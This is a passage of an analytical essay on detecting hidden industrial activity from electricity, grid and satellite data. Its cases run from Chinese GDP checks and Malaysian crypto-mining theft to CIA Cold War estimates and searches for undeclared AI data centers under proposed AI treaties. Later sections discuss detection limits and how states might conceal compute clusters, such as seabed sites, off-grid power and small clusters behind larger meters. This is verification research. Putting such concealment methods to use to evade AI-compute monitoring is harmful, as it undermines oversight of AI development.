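The best-known use of electricity to check official figures comes from Li Keqiang, later China's premier. As a provincial leader, Li told an American diplomat that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he followed the local economy through electricity, rail freight and bank loans instead. Economists combined these three measures into an index. One version gave 30% of the weight to electricity, 10% to rail freight and the rest to loans, according to *Qiang Ker-ching*, an article on the index's history. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later proposed replacing loans with a measure of the money supply, because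 the bank credit figures did not reflect a crackdown on unofficial lending.

The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, used the indicators to argue that China's economy slowed far more in 2008–09 than the government admitted, then recovered faster than it reported. Electricity production grew faster than GDP from 2001 to 2007, more slowly in 2008 and 2009, and faster again in 2010. Growth in rail freight collapsed during the financial crisis, while GDP growth barely changed. Growth during the Asian financial crisis was similarly disputed. The official rate averaged 7.7% in 1998–99, while estimates from energy production, air travel and trade ranged from 2 to 5%.

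Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013), in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, reached a different conclusion for 2012, when some commentators again suspected a hidden slowdown. They found that reported GDP and industrial production were consistent with electricity production and with trade volumes reported outside China.

Electricity data alone are a weak check on a government's economic statistics because the government publishes both. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) therefore used trading partners' records of their exports to China from 2000 to 2014, which Chinese officials cannot alter. These imports are also an imperfect measure of domestic output, since some are parts that Chinese factories assemble and re-export.

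The two sides looked at different years, so both may be right. But the argument about 2008–09 is weaker than it looks, because a slump in heavy industry cuts electricity and freight growth much more than GDP growth, as in the example above. Taken at face value, the same comparison would also imply that China understated its growth from 2001 to 2007. The electricity data are more consistent with official figures that smooth out booms and slumps than with the kind of constant exaggeration Martínez inferred from night lights.

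*Qiang Ker-ching* points out that the index can still be useful when the ratio of electricity to GDP falls, because departures from a steady trend still reveal upturns and downturns. The pandemic damaged the index more than the falling ratio did. Shops, airlines and the property market suffered far more than industry, so electricity use and rail freight did not reflect much of the downturn.

### Estimating the shadow economy

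Kaufmann and Kaliberda used electricity to measure economic activity that people hide from the tax office. They assumed that total output, official and unofficial together, changes at the same rate as electricity use. If official GDP falls faster than electricity use, unofficial output must have grown to fill the gap. Its share of the whole economy is

u = 1 − (1 − u₀) × G / E

Here u₀ is the unofficial share at the start, G is official GDP divided by its starting value, and E is electricity use divided by its starting value.

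For Ukraine they took a starting share of 12% in 1989 from earlier research on the Soviet economy. By 1994 official GDP had fallen to 44.1% of its 1989 level, but electricity use only to 74.7%. The formula gives

u = 1 − 0.88 × 0.441 / 0.747 = 0.48.

The paper's figure is 48.5%, calculated from slightly different index numbers. Changing the starting share from 12% to 8% or 16% shifts the 1994 result by only about two percentage points.

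The assumption about electricity matters more. If Ukrainian factories used 20% more electricity per unit of output in 1994 than in 1989, perhaps because half-empty plants still needed light and heating, the unofficial share would be 38%. If they used 20% less, it would be 58%. Kaufmann and Kaliberda list influences in both directions and expect them to roughly cancel out. Their two more cautious scenarios give 45.7% and 44.3%, but the second allows for only a 5% loss of efficiency.

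Surveys give the Ukraine result some support. Private firms in 1993–95 estimated that 47 to 59% of their business was unofficial, and a small sample of state firms suggested a third or more. Across sixteen countries, the average unofficial share of the economy in 1994 was 36 to 39% in the former Soviet Union and 21 to 24% in central and eastern Europe. Country estimates ranged from about 10% in Uzbekistan to over 50% in Georgia and Azerbaijan. Kaufmann and Kaliberda left out Kyrgyzstan because people there had switched to electricity from other fuels, which would have looked like growth in the shadow economy.

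Lackó (2000), in *Hidden Economy*, criticised this method and proposed one based on household electricity use in 20 countries. As Hanousek and Palda describe it, Lackó assumed that most hidden production takes place at home or rises and falls with work done there. One regression relates the hidden economy to tax rates, government spending and household size. A second uses the same factors to explain household electricity use, and Lackó attributes the part they explain to hidden production. Lackó's working paper *Do Power Consumption Data Tell the Story?* found that, in 18 post-socialist economies, recorded changes in the mix of industries explained more of the change in electricity use per unit of GDP than the hidden economy did.

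Hanousek and Palda compared the two kinds of estimate. The estimates based on total electricity come from a 1997 study by Kaufmann and two other economists.

| Country | Hidden economy in 1994, from total electricity (%) | From household electricity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| Hungary | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Poland | 15.2 | 32.8 |
| Slovakia | 14.6 | 22.3 |

Estimates of the hidden economy differ depending on whether they are based on total or household electricity use. For Poland, one estimate is more than twice the other. For Slovakia, the estimate based on total use fell between 1992 and 1994, while the one based on household use rose by half.

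They also tested whether the estimates partly reflected the weather. In 26 year-to-year changes from these four countries, a winter 1 °C colder than the previous one was associated with an increase of about 1.5 percentage points (standard error 0.4) in the estimated shadow economy. Colder weather raises heating demand, and the method counts the extra electricity as hidden output. The sample is small, and the relation reverses when the analysis does not focus on yearly changes, but the result is still a good reason to distrust small movements in these estimates. In *Measuring Underground (Unobserved, Non-Observed, Unrecorded) Economies in Transition Countries*, Feige and Urban urge economists to admit how little they know about underground economies.

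Even a perfect estimate of this kind would do little to help find hidden factories. Kaufmann and Kaliberda stress that much unofficial production took place inside large, well-known state enterprises, which omitted part of it from their accounts. The electricity used for this production was still metered.

### The balance of a grid

Finding electricity that nobody has recorded requires a different calculation. Whatever enters a grid must leave it, so

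remainder = generation + imports − exports − metered use − technical losses.

Technical losses are the heat given off by wires and transformers. The remainder includes theft, other unrecorded load, and all errors in the other terms.

Losses are usually the least certain term, because utilities calculate much of the total from network models. The heat produced in a wire grows with the square of the current, so 10% more current means 21% more heat. An estimate based on average load will therefore be too low when load varies widely over the day.

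Suppose a grid generates an average of 50 GW and trades no electricity with its neighbours. Its meters record 46 GW of use, and its engineers calculate losses of 4 GW, or 8%, so all the electricity seems to be accounted for. But if the true losses are 7%, or 3.5 GW, an unrecorded load used the other 500 MW. That is more than six times the 80 MW that our imaginary plant draws from the grid.

Meters also introduce errors. Random errors across millions of meters largely cancel, but an error shared by many meters does not. If an ageing type of meter made recorded use 0.5% too low across the whole country, the remainder would include a false load of about 230 MW.

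A 500 MW load may stay hidden in this error, and the balance can reliably detect only much larger loads. If the error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the first section's criterion of 4.6 standard deviations gives a detection limit of 2.3 GW. Comparing the grid with its own past helps, as it did for warm roofs. If the remainder normally changes by only 0.2 percentage points from year to year, a sudden addition of 460 MW would stand out. A load that grew by a few megawatts a month might go unnoticed, because analysts could attribute the change to ageing equipment.

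Metering smaller parts of the grid reduces the error much further. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a district, and a transformer at its far end may serve a single street. The table uses typical round numbers for the loads and assumes that losses at every level are uncertain by one percentage point.

| Where the meter is | Average load | One percentage point | Detection limit |
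|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 50 GW | 500 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Large substation | 200 MW | 2 MW | 9.2 MW |
| Feeder | 5 MW | 50 kW | 230 kW |
| Street transformer | 200 kW | 2 kW | 9.2 kW |

Our 50 GW grid would have about 10,000 such feeders. At a threshold of three standard deviations, about 14 of them would raise a false alarm at each check, which inspectors could handle. Checking 250,000 street transformers instead would produce about 340 false alarms.

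Someone trying to hide a 500 MW load from the feeder meters might spread it evenly over all 10,000 feeders, adding 50 kW to each, which is too little to notice on any one of them. But if the errors on different feeders are independent, they largely cancel when the remainders are added together. The sum is then uncertain by only 5 MW, so the 500 MW would be obvious. An error common to all the feeders, such as a wrong assumption about the resistance of the wires, would not cancel.

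A large plant can't easily draw its power unnoticed from ordinary feeders. The hypothetical plant would need the full capacity of about 16 feeders, so it would have its own high-voltage connection, which the utility would have to build or at least approve. If the plant paid its bills, its electricity would count as metered use and the unmetered remainder would not change. An analyst would then have to judge whether the customer's stated business could plausibly use so much power.

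### Illegal mining

The best evidence on unrecorded loads comes from cryptocurrency mining. Miners need little besides computers, an internet connection and cheap electricity, and those who steal the electricity have a strong reason to hide.

Malaysia has published unusually detailed figures on power theft. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 14,489 premises stealing power between 2020 and November 2025, with losses of 5.14 billion ringgit. Most of the theft, though perhaps not all, was for crypto mining. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* gives a slightly earlier count, limited to mining, of 13,827 premises and 4.57 billion ringgit up to August 2025. DW puts that loss at more than a billion dollars.

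At an assumed price of 0.40 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, 5.14 billion ringgit would buy about 13 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 250 MW over nearly six years. The grid of peninsular Malaysia carries very roughly 15 GW, so the thieves took less than 2% of its load. A national electricity balance with an error of one percentage point could not have reliably revealed this loss, even though the stolen electricity was worth a billion dollars.

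Single sites are tiny by comparison. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid. A modern machine draws about 3.3 kW, so the average raid found around 80 kW of load, less than a workshop with a few dozen machine tools uses. The 629 arrests reported in The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) come to about one for every five raids.

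To find such sites, the utility tracks sudden rises in demand, checks meters for tampering, and keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants. It has also tried out meters on distribution transformers (last row of the table above). The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones flown over shops and abandoned houses to find unexpected heat, and police who carry handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Some residents complained of strange bird calls, and officers discovered that miners were playing nature recordings to cover the noise of their machines.

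It is less clear how long the sites ran. In July 2026 police in the state of Johor seized 71 machines from four rented premises. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the machines had run around the clock for about a month. Together they would have drawn about 230 kW. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the value of the cryptocurrency they earned in that time at 25,200 to 31,500 dollars.

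The national figures suggest that many others lasted longer. The average loss per premises was about 355,000 ringgit, or 890,000 kilowatt-hours at the assumed price. A site drawing 80 kW would take about 15 months to use that much. The estimate is rough because losses varied widely between premises and the utility's figures may include other kinds of theft.

Enforcement has not ended the practice. In November 2026 police seized another 48 bitcoin machines in the state of Perak, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*. Miners who lose one site can rent another, and The Star reports that they move between empty shops and deserted houses.

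Iran and China have had larger cases. Iran licenses some miners, but after blackouts in May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for four months and said that about 85% of it was unlicensed. China banned mining altogether the same year. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who locate miners by their internet addresses, found that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell to zero in July 2021 but was back above a fifth in September. The whole bitcoin network then used very roughly 10 GW, so China's share was about 2 GW. That is a very large load for a hidden industry, but only about 0.2% of the average load on China's grid. Internet addresses can mislead, because miners can route their connections through other countries, but here they gave far better evidence than a national electricity balance could have.

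### The Urals grid in a magazine photograph

*The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's account from inside the CIA, describes how the agency estimated the power going to Soviet nuclear plants in the 1950s without access to the grid. The agency wanted the figure because a plant's output of fissile material is directly proportional to the electricity it consumes.

The Soviet Union hid these plants by building its nuclear cities deep inside the country in dense forest and leaving them off maps, as *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes. Censors also checked everything published about electricity in the Urals. The only serious discussions of the whole network that the CIA had were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

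One group of CIA analysts used a form of the grid balance, estimating how much power the region generated and how much ordinary customers used, then attributing the difference to the nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, tried to trace the lines and generators that served each site. Managers doubted that either approach would give a reliable answer.

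In August 1958 Reeves found in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet magazine, a photograph of the Urals grid's control room. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. The censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph showed only part of the diagram.

Reeves first identified a hydroelectric station near Perm by its unusual arrangement of lines, which he knew from a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications described two 220-kilovolt lines from there to Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the next substation, and he followed another line to Chelyabinsk. He could then check the symbols against the findings of a British delegation that had visited two power stations in 1957. The delegation had counted five and eight generators, and the boards he had matched to those stations had five and eight dots.

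The line to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was outside the picture. According to a Soviet book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals, a new line ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. When Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. Photographs from high-altitude balloons showed the cleared strips under other lines, and a copy of the magazine picture that included slightly more at the top showed another substation. Over five months, he used 103 Soviet publications, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

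| Site | Estimate of April 1959 (MW of electricity) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 | 15% |
| Kyshtym, plutonium production | 150 | 30% |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose then unknown | up to 100 | none given |

In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites. The photographs showed that Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons. According to a detailed study of the Verkh Neyvinsk photographs, Reeves's estimate was about 10% too high. That study also relied on interpreting photographs, so it does not prove that the estimate was within 10% of the real load. But the photographs also confirmed most of the substations he had deduced, so his estimate is unlikely to have been a lucky guess.

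The method worked because gaseous diffusion uses so much electricity. Seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines served Verkh Neyvinsk. Older centrifuges needed roughly a tenth as much power as gaseous diffusion, and modern ones need only about a fiftieth, so a modern plant with the same output might draw 20 MW. A single line could carry that load, which is far smaller than the 150 MW error on Reeves's estimate.

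### Private generators and missing records

Reeves could estimate the load at Kyshtym because its main supplier, the nearby Argayash power station, was connected to the Urals grid and appeared on the control-room board. If Argayash had served only the nuclear site and had no grid connection, the operators in Sverdlovsk would have had no reason to include it. Similarly, a plant powered by its own off-grid gas turbines, diesel generators or hydroelectric dam adds nothing to grid generation or metered use, so the difference between them stays the same however much electricity the plant consumes.

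Fuel records can partly replace grid records in such cases. At Southaven, for instance, the scheduled gas deliveries provided a check on how hard the turbines were running. But an outsider would need access to those records, and a plant supplied by a private dam or gas well may have none.

A government that controls the statistics has even easier ways to hide a load. On our 50 GW grid, raising the published losses from 7 to 8% would hide 500 MW, and no outsider could prove the change false without measuring the network. Officials could also report the hidden plant's electricity use as part of an aluminium smelter's, or leave out both the plant and the power station that supplies it, in which case the published figures would still balance exactly.

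Neighbouring countries keep their own records of the electricity they trade, which makes imports and exports harder to falsify. If a government publishes no grid data, an analyst has to estimate both supply and ordinary demand, and the errors in those estimates can easily exceed the unrecorded load.

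## Searching for a site that is on no list

A government can falsify its own grid statistics but not the images that other countries' satellites take, so an outsider can still search those images for an unlisted plant. This search takes billions of comparisons, nearly all of them at places where there is nothing to find, whereas checking a known site takes only one, and the analyst knows roughly what to expect there.

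### False alarms in a complete image

Earth's land covers about 149 million square kilometres. With pixels 60 metres wide, like those of Landsat-7's thermal sensor, one complete image holds about 41 billion readings. If these follow a normal distribution, noise alone pushes one reading in 3.5 million more than five standard deviations (5σ) above the average:

41 billion / 3.5 million = about 12,000 chance detections.

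If ten hidden plants also crossed the threshold, fewer than one flagged pixel in a thousand would contain a plant.

| Threshold | Chance detections in one complete image | Source found 19 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 56 million | 4.6σ |
| 4σ | 1.3 million | 5.6σ |
| 5σ | 12,000 | 6.6σ |
| 6σ | 41 | 7.6σ |
| 7σ | practically none | 8.6σ |

Raising the threshold from 5σ to 7σ would remove practically every chance detection caused by normally distributed noise, and a source would have to be only 30% stronger to be found reliably. But sunlit steel roofs, greenhouses, smouldering waste and paper mills produce signals far outside the normal distribution. If one pixel in a million contains something of this kind, the image has 41,000 of them, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would exclude most hidden plants too. Small tests can easily miss this problem. The methane software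 described earlier raised false alarms only in the larger of its two tests.

Searching only built-up land, very roughly 1% of the total, would cut the 12,000 chance detections to about 120. But this requires an up-to-date map of buildings, and it would miss a plant inside a mountain.

### Repeated passes and independent signals

Random noise changes from one pass to the next, so an analyst can require a pixel to be bright in more than one image. At a threshold of 3σ, noise would push 56 million pixels above the threshold in one image, about 75,000 in both of two images and about 100 in all of three. A source that the sensor detects 19 times out of 20 would pass the three-image test 86% of the time.

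Averaging the images also reduces random noise, but it leaves the lasting differences between places. If σₙ is the random noise in one reading and σₚ is the standard deviation of those lasting differences, the average of N readings scatters by

σ = √(σₙ² / N + σₚ²).

With the first section's sensor noise of 0.2 °C and spread of 2 °C between roofs, σ is 2.01 °C for one image and 2.00 °C for a hundred. More images barely help because a dark roof that looks too warm in the first image will look too warm in most of the others.

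Comparing each place with its own past removes these lasting differences. It also misses any plant that was already running when the record began, and a new supermarket can stand out as clearly as a new plant.

A different kind of measurement can help separate them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce limits on AI, recommends combining images with electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Suppose thermal images flag 1% of them, or 59,000, and electricity records also flag 1%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 590 buildings would be on both lists.

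The two signals are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as fully independent. Cold stores and hospitals have warm cooling equipment and use a lot of power around the clock. If a fifth of the buildings flagged for heat also had unusual electricity use, the combined list would have about 12,000 entries instead of 590.

### Flag, inspect and compare

No satellite can monitor all the world's land in fine detail, so a search usually starts with a coarse sensor that covers a wide area. The analyst then uses a sharper sensor to examine the places flagged by the first, and compares the results with registers of known plants.

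Companies already search this way for ships that are missing from tracking records, much as a plant can be missing from every register. According to Scientific American, HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that pick up radio transmissions and can revisit most places about every hour. If a ship switches off the system that reports its position but leaves its radar on, the satellites can still locate it. Imaging satellites can then confirm what is there.

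Inspecting only flagged places saves time and money. HotSat-1 would have taken about 130 years to photograph all the world's land, but it could have inspected 12,000 flagged places in 60 cloudless days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices of about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial images. Even at the lowest price, one complete image of the world's land would cost about 2.2 billion dollars.

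This method's weakness is that the sharp sensor never images a place the coarse one missed. For example, the coarse sensor would probably flag our imaginary 100 MW plant only for its outdoor lamps, and only if the land around it were otherwise dark.

Even distinctive targets take a lot of checking. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes a worldwide search of high-resolution images for solar farms and onshore wind turbines. The researchers needed a second model to filter out false detections, and they describe such filtering as labour-intensive. Factories vary more in appearance than solar panels and turbines, which look much the same everywhere.

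Comparing detections with registers can introduce errors. If a register listed 95% of the 20,100 sites in the Nightfire catalog, about 1,000 would remain unmatched, even if nobody had hidden anything. The 302 unmatched NOx sources are a real example. A generous matching distance causes the opposite error. The NOx study used 15 kilometres, so emissions from a hidden plant 10 kilometres from a listed power station would have been attributed to that station.

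### Epoch AI's search for data centers

Data centers are a useful test of these methods because most owners do not hide them and several groups are looking for them. Epoch AI rarely starts its search with an image. In one case, a New York Times report pointed it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and its researchers searched satellite images of Madison County. They found big new buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, which matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

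The news report had narrowed the search from all the world's land to about 1,900 square kilometres, or about 530,000 60-metre pixels. At a 5σ threshold, chance would produce only about 0.15 detections in that area.

Once Epoch AI has found a candidate building, it looks for three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then uses the cooling equipment to estimate power:

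computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. The peak overhead ratio is the site's total power capacity divided by the power capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from details such as the number and width of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products.

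At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Such close agreement is unusual. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's result was 77% to 118% of it. The group had tuned the model on some of these comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes even larger errors. Analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

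Permits and company statements can be used to check estimates. For each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six power estimates between 139 and 190 MW and chose 147. Some buildings have far fewer visible features to measure. Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers with a combined computing capacity of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest, with 1,246 MW. The sites averaged about 160 MW, so the list mostly covers very large data centers.

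The list's coverage has grown quickly. It covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, with 86 sites. The rise since then, to 46%, is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the computing capacity at its listed sites with the total estimated from chip sales. The shortfall suggests how much capacity is elsewhere, but not where it is or whether anyone is hiding it. Much of it may be in smaller data centers, which the group tends to miss.

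The list also covers some countries more fully than others. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, and attributes this to limited public evidence rather than a lack of construction. The Washington Times (2025) describes a list by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP that gives the addresses and computing capacity of 207 AI data centers in China. The two lists may define an AI data center differently, but a site missing from one public list can be on another.

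### Building work comes before heat

A data center gives off little heat until its computers run, but builders may clear the land two years earlier. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the Abilene campus takes around two years to build and needs more land than 450 football pitches. That is about 3 square kilometres, or more than 30,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The power connection can also be visible before the site gives off heat. A new line through forest might need a cleared strip 50 metres wide and perhaps many kilometres long, which would be five pixels across.

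The Federation of American Scientists followed one such project, a 100 MW data center that Khazna is building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. As of April 2025, Khazna expected to complete the first phase in December 2026, so construction was visible about two and a half years before the data center was due to produce its full heat.

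The images were also more reliable than the company's announcements. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame appears to have been nearing completion only in August.

At xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, the federation identified three substations. One was about the same size as another with a planned capacity of 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, 20 more than the federation says the company had permission to install.

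In all of this work, the analyst already knew which site to examine. Builders were also putting up houses beside the Ajman site, and newly cleared ground looks similar whatever they plan to build on it. The federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. The images work best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller sites may occupy existing buildings and require little visible construction.

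### Could an undeclared data center be found?

Several proposed international agreements would limit the development of advanced AI, and a country could break one by using an undeclared data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists thermal images and power monitoring among ten ways to check compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues expect infrared and other images to help find hidden data centers, especially if inspectors can visit suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten objected that this literature had not examined how small a site must be to escape such methods.

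They conclude that most sites of about 10 MW or more are detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. A 10 MW data center can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where a large group of cooling towers would look out of place. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

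The argument is plausible, but 3% of the smaller buildings is still about 175,000. An analyst would have to distinguish large cooling towers from the small ones on ordinary roofs.

The 10 MW figure comes largely from one test of an image classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and they do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of American commercial buildings, inspectors would have to check 59,000 buildings.

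Epoch AI is more optimistic about large sites and argues in *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* that the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree, but warn that deliberate concealment could leave even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips undetected. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of these chips draw about 130 MW.

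Records of chip sales set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But a million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, so a hidden site could still be larger than any on Epoch AI's list.

The most optimistic assessment is Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, which argues that a government with reliable data from its own grid could often find clusters of just 16 H100s. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. It runs around the clock, so its average load is close to its peak, whereas most businesses use much less power at night and typically average about half their peak.

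In measurements from the California Institute of Technology's campus, ordinary daytime changes of 30 to 53 kW on a meter carrying about 1 MW could hide a 26 kW cluster switching on. At night, the same 26 kW increase would be seven to eight times the typical background noise. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line would make it five to seven times the noise by day. Parshall has not yet tested this precision on the meters that utilities use at the head of a feeder.

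The number of false alarms is also uncertain. Parshall proposes flagging buildings with an average load above 50 kW if the average exceeds 90% of the peak in a typical month. Six of 796 measured buildings met this condition, but only about 7.5 of 492,000 did in a model of the whole American building stock. If the measured sample were representative, the rule would flag about 3,700 buildings nationwide instead of seven or eight. Inspectors could handle either number, but the sample was not random, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

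Experience in Canada supports the basic idea. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of nearly 100 MW. The utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its lines with those from customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical farm used 20 to 40 kW, about as much as the 16-chip cluster.

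A cluster behind the meter of a much larger business would be harder to detect, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. If k of N possible sites contain a cluster, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

For 131 clusters among 235,000 sites, this gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. With 13 clusters, the number rises to about 24,000 a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit the right building. Finding a single secret cluster is much harder than finding one member of a large network, because inspectors would have to visit 95% of the possible sites to have a 95% chance of finding it.

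Parshall and the more pessimistic researchers are partly answering different questions. Parshall assumes that a government trusts its meters, can use their data and has the power to inspect. The study leaves out off-grid power, which Scher and Thiergart think a state might be able to generate secretly in large amounts. A foreign observer without grid data or inspections would have to rely mainly on images and intelligence. For sites larger than 10 MW, Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

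Surroundings can make even a large heat source hard to find. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that natural variations in sea temperature would usually hide the heat from a 150 to 200 MW data center on the seabed. They think such a site would be much easier to detect during construction and maintenance. For example, it would need a power cable, and only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables.

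Intelligence agencies may do better than these public assessments suggest, but nobody outside them knows by how much. Optics limits the detail a thermal satellite can resolve. With a mirror 2.4 metres wide, the size of the Hubble telescope's, a satellite 300 kilometres up could resolve details of about 1.25 metres at a wavelength of 10 micrometres. That would be nearly three times as fine as HotSat-2's images, but whether such a satellite exists is not public. Agencies can also use informants, intercepted messages and sensors on the ground. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation, which suggests that it considers present methods inadequate.

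## The smallest hidden industry that would show

Outsiders don't know the detection limits of intelligence agencies, but we can compare the limits of public methods. Here, "hidden industry" means any energy-using plant missing from public lists, whether or not anyone is trying to conceal it.

### The limits side by side

For each signal, the table gives the smallest plant an analyst could expect to find at a known site and the smallest in a blind search, with no hint of where to look. M marks a figure from observation, C one from calculation, and J a judgement. Figures are in megawatts of electricity unless otherwise stated.

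| Signal | Known site (MW) | Blind search (MW) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor lamps | 0.0002 (C) | 0.001 (J) | dark surroundings, lamps on at 1:30 a.m. |
| Open flame | 0.2 of radiant heat (C) | 0.2 of radiant heat (J) | 1,800 K, many clear nights |
| Warm roof, 90-metre pixels | 14 (C), seen at 1,000 (M) | no useful limit (J) | 4% of the heat leaves through the roof, earlier images exist |
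| Rooftop chillers, 3.5-metre pixels | 1 (C), seen at about 700 (M) | no useful limit (J) | clear sky, sensor noise only |
| Cooling pond | 10 of heat (C) | 100 of heat (J) | as much heat per square metre as at Chernobyl |
| Vapour from cooling towers | 40 to 70 of heat (M) | no useful limit (J) | 1-metre pixels, air not too dry |
| NOx from gas turbines | 1,100 installed (C) | 430 to 2,300 installed (C) | no catalytic cleaning |
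| CO2 from gas turbines | 230 (C) | 3,700 (C) | fine pixels for a known site, coarse ones for a blind search |
| Unrecorded load on a 50 GW grid | 0.23 (C) | 0.23 to 2,300 (C) | meters on every feeder for the low figure, national totals for the high one |
| Buildings and cooling equipment | any size (J) | 10 in one test (M), 100 in practice (J) | data centers that nobody is hiding |
| Solar panels | 0.002 at peak (M) | 0.6 at peak (M) | aerial photographs for a known site, satellite images for a blind search |

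Very small lamps and flames would show, but a plant may have neither. The calculated detection limits for warm roofs and chillers are less certain than they look. The bitcoin mine that SatVu imaged in Texas probably uses about 700 times as much power as the calculated limit for chillers, so the image provides little evidence about whether a plant near that limit would show.

The weakest source of waste heat that anyone observed is a reactor at Khushab in Pakistan. Zhang and von Hippel estimated its thermal power at 40 to 70 MW, and could barely see vapour over some of its cooling vents in images from February 2000. They expected Israel's Dimona reactor, which is about the same size, to be hard to check because a plume may not form in dry desert air.

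The NOx limit can be lower in a blind search than at a known site because the global catalog averaged more than three years of data, while the known-site figure is calculated for four months. The range of 430 to 2,300 MW comes from the unresolved disagreement over how much NOx the Southaven turbines emit.

### Four ways to power the same plant

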